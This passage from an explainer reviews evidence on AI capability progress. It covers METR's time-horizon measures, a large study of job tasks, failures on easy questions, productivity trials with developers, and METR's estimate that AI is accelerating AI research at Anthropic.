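In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of work. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in American jobs and used GPT-4 to pick those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected one or two concrete examples of each of 6,648 tasks and had five of 41 models answer each example. People with experience in the job estimated how long the example would take a worker and judged whether a manager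 would accept the answer. They made more than 60,000 judgments.

They considered 60% of the answers good enough to use without editing. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. When tasks took people ten times as long, a 60% success rate fell to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues also fitted their formula to METR's original data, and there the same increase would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%. They call this steeper decline a "crashing wave", because a small improvement can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success at tasks of a particular length. They call the flatter decline a "rising tide", because success improves gradually at every length.

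The subject of the work doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the slope in computing and mathematical jobs was almost as flat as in the whole sample. Mertens and colleagues also found that METR's slope stayed steep when they removed the shortest tasks, and that errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap. They suspect that METR's tasks have more clearly defined answers.

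The design of the test may also flatten the curve. Each prompt contained all the information the task required, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Suppose a worker takes three days to recommend a supplier and spends most of that time collecting quotations. If the prompt includes the quotations, the model only has to compare them and write a page, but this still counts as a three-day task.

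The time horizon in this study doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than in most of METR's estimates. However, when the curve is flat, a small rise in success lengthens the time horizon a lot. At this rate, the time horizon becomes about 22 times as long in a year. On the flat slope, the chance of success at a given task length only has to rise from 50% to 59% for that to happen. On the slope from METR's data, it would have to rise from 50% to 81%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

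Reliability was much lower than the doubling time might suggest. The 80% time horizon never exceeded about five minutes during the study.

### Without written reasoning or tools

A model's results also depend on what it can do before it answers. Recent models usually write out their reasoning first, and METR's agents can run programs and correct their mistakes. When leading models have to answer immediately, with no written reasoning, their time horizon is about three minutes, according to a 2026 estimate. People are similarly restricted when they do long multiplication in their heads.

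Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three of its measures but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have recently focused their training on models with tools. But its data for this test cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change in pace.

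### Work that needs a human judge

METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, meaning tasks closer to the conditions of real work. Later, METR found that agents succeeded much less often when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored automatically. For example, a program can pass every test but be so badly organized that developers don't want to maintain it.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

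The models are improving at designing tests. METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently, a design can come close to METR's standard and still not be one its staff would use. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on this kind of task to remain hard to establish.

Software is likely to be ahead of other work because developers train models by rewarding successful answers, which is much easier when a computer can check them. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's chart therefore covers some of the work that training improves most easily.

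OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of this gap may come from differences in whose working times are used to measure task length. On METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's figures use the times of employees who know the work, that difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam's comparison also relies on extrapolations from other benchmarks, and 80% time horizons are sensitive to which curve is fitted to the data.

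Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is harder to explain by a difference between employees and contractors, because a constant difference would not affect the growth rate.

### Failures on easy questions

Leading models still sometimes fail at tasks that take people only seconds. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy and would be surprised to see a leading model get wrong. In one question, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

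The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average score fell to 86%. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between getting a group right at least once and getting it right consistently was 80 percentage points.

We would expect part of the drop from a stricter score. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its mistakes are independent, the chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or 89%. If it got every question wrong in a few groups and every question right in the others, the score would stay at 97%. A score of 86% therefore suggests that mistakes are spread over many groups, which makes them hard for a user to predict.

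The questions are not a random sample of easy tasks, so the failure rate doesn't apply to everyday work. But the pattern of failures fits METR's results. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. Kelly and colleagues contrast these mistakes with recent achievements such as AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Ranking tasks by how long they take people would put the easy questions below the Navier–Stokes work, but it wouldn't predict that a system able to help with that work might fail at them.

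### Scores that rise together

Despite this unevenness, models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. It gives each model one ability score, using an approach similar to item response theory. That score would be a poor summary if every benchmark ranked the models differently.

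Other evidence points to broad improvement. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by similar amounts in most kinds of job, and METR found exponential growth in several fields.

This doesn't necessarily mean that one general ability explains all the scores. Newer models usually have more training data, more computing power and better training methods, so they would improve at most things even if the abilities were otherwise unrelated. Similarly, combining age groups strengthened the link between speed and intelligence in Der and Deary's study.

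Comparing models from the same period removes much of this effect. When Mertens and colleagues allowed for release date, larger models were clearly better than smaller ones on short tasks but only modestly better on long ones. An estimate of a larger model's lead on long tasks based on its lead on short ones would therefore be too high.

A shared scale may also have unequal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same increase in temperature. An index can show that one model is ahead of another, but a ten-point gain near the top may be a larger or smaller improvement than one near the bottom.

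### Problems that nobody had solved

Human time is undefined for a task that no person has finished. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The 35 years that the conjecture went unproved can't be used as its human time, because nobody worked on it continuously and several people may have worked on it at once.

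Failed attempts give only a lower limit on how long a task takes. Suppose mathematicians had spent 10,000 hours on the problem without success, and that every hour had the same chance of producing a proof. If a proof took less than about 3,300 hours on average, they would have had a more than 95% chance of finding one. The true average is therefore probably longer, but we can't tell from the failures whether it is 5,000 hours or five million.

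Inferring human times from AI results, as Liu and colleagues do for other tasks, doesn't help much either. If only the newest system has solved a problem, the results show little about how much harder it is than problems other systems can solve. The tasks used to calibrate the scale in hours are also far shorter than a research project in mathematics.

Even a measured time would depend on what people already know. A mathematician who has read the new proof could reconstruct it much sooner than anyone could have discovered it. Human time can therefore be used to compare systems on work people know how to do, but not on discoveries that go beyond it. Such discoveries may be the best evidence of exceptional ability.

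### Whether programmers save time

Researchers can measure whether people finish tasks sooner with AI, instead of rating how difficult the tasks are. In a 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

This result applies to models from early 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), more recent models do speed up developers materially, but the trial can no longer measure the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it.

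Leaving out tasks that AI speeds up makes AI look less useful. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save five of the 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, AI would save only two of the remaining 14 hours, or about 14%.

Many developers now also run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes a developer one hour by hand and 90 minutes when supervising an agent. AI appears to make the work take 50% longer if that task is timed alone, but a developer who supervises three agents at once finishes three tasks in those 90 minutes, twice as many as by hand.

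Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the 2025 trial. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

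Counting output can also mislead, because more code isn't always more useful work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter meaning for claims that AI multiplies productivity. If AI makes a company's staff four times as productive, the company should be just as happy to lose all AI assistance and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models help this much.

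### When only part of a job gets faster

A large speed-up in programming can have a much smaller effect on a whole project. Suppose a project takes 40 hours, of which 32 (80%) are programming and eight are meetings, decisions and checks. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the 32 hours become 3.2, but the other eight remain:

overall speed-up = 40 / (8 + 3.2) = 3.6

As with Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip, the unchanged part sets a limit, which here is a fivefold speed-up.

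The remaining work can also grow. If people need four extra hours to check what the AI has written, the project takes 15.2 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.6. But AI may also shorten the meetings or make some of the checks unnecessary. A team may also choose a different project once programming takes little time, such as trying ten designs instead of one. The new project might take just as long but be much more valuable, and its completion time wouldn't show the improvement.

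### Research at Anthropic

For forecasts of AI progress, the most important question of this kind is whether AI speeds up AI research itself. METR studied this question inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

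METR's central estimate is based on how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, so it avoids some of the difficulties of timing individual tasks. METR found that the models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train them didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

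In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He points out that the public models alone could be read as steady progress with one sudden jump, at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased internal models make a continuing acceleration much more plausible.

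The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Lewis's objection applies here too. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on an index in one year and 20 in the next. Progress has doubled only if the later points are as hard to gain as the earlier ones.

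These differences matter for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The central estimate supports this view, though much of the range lies below the threshold.

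Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI has doubled the pace of research, it must already speed up a large part of the work. Making one part ten times as fast doubles the speed of the whole only if that part originally took about 56% of the time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.
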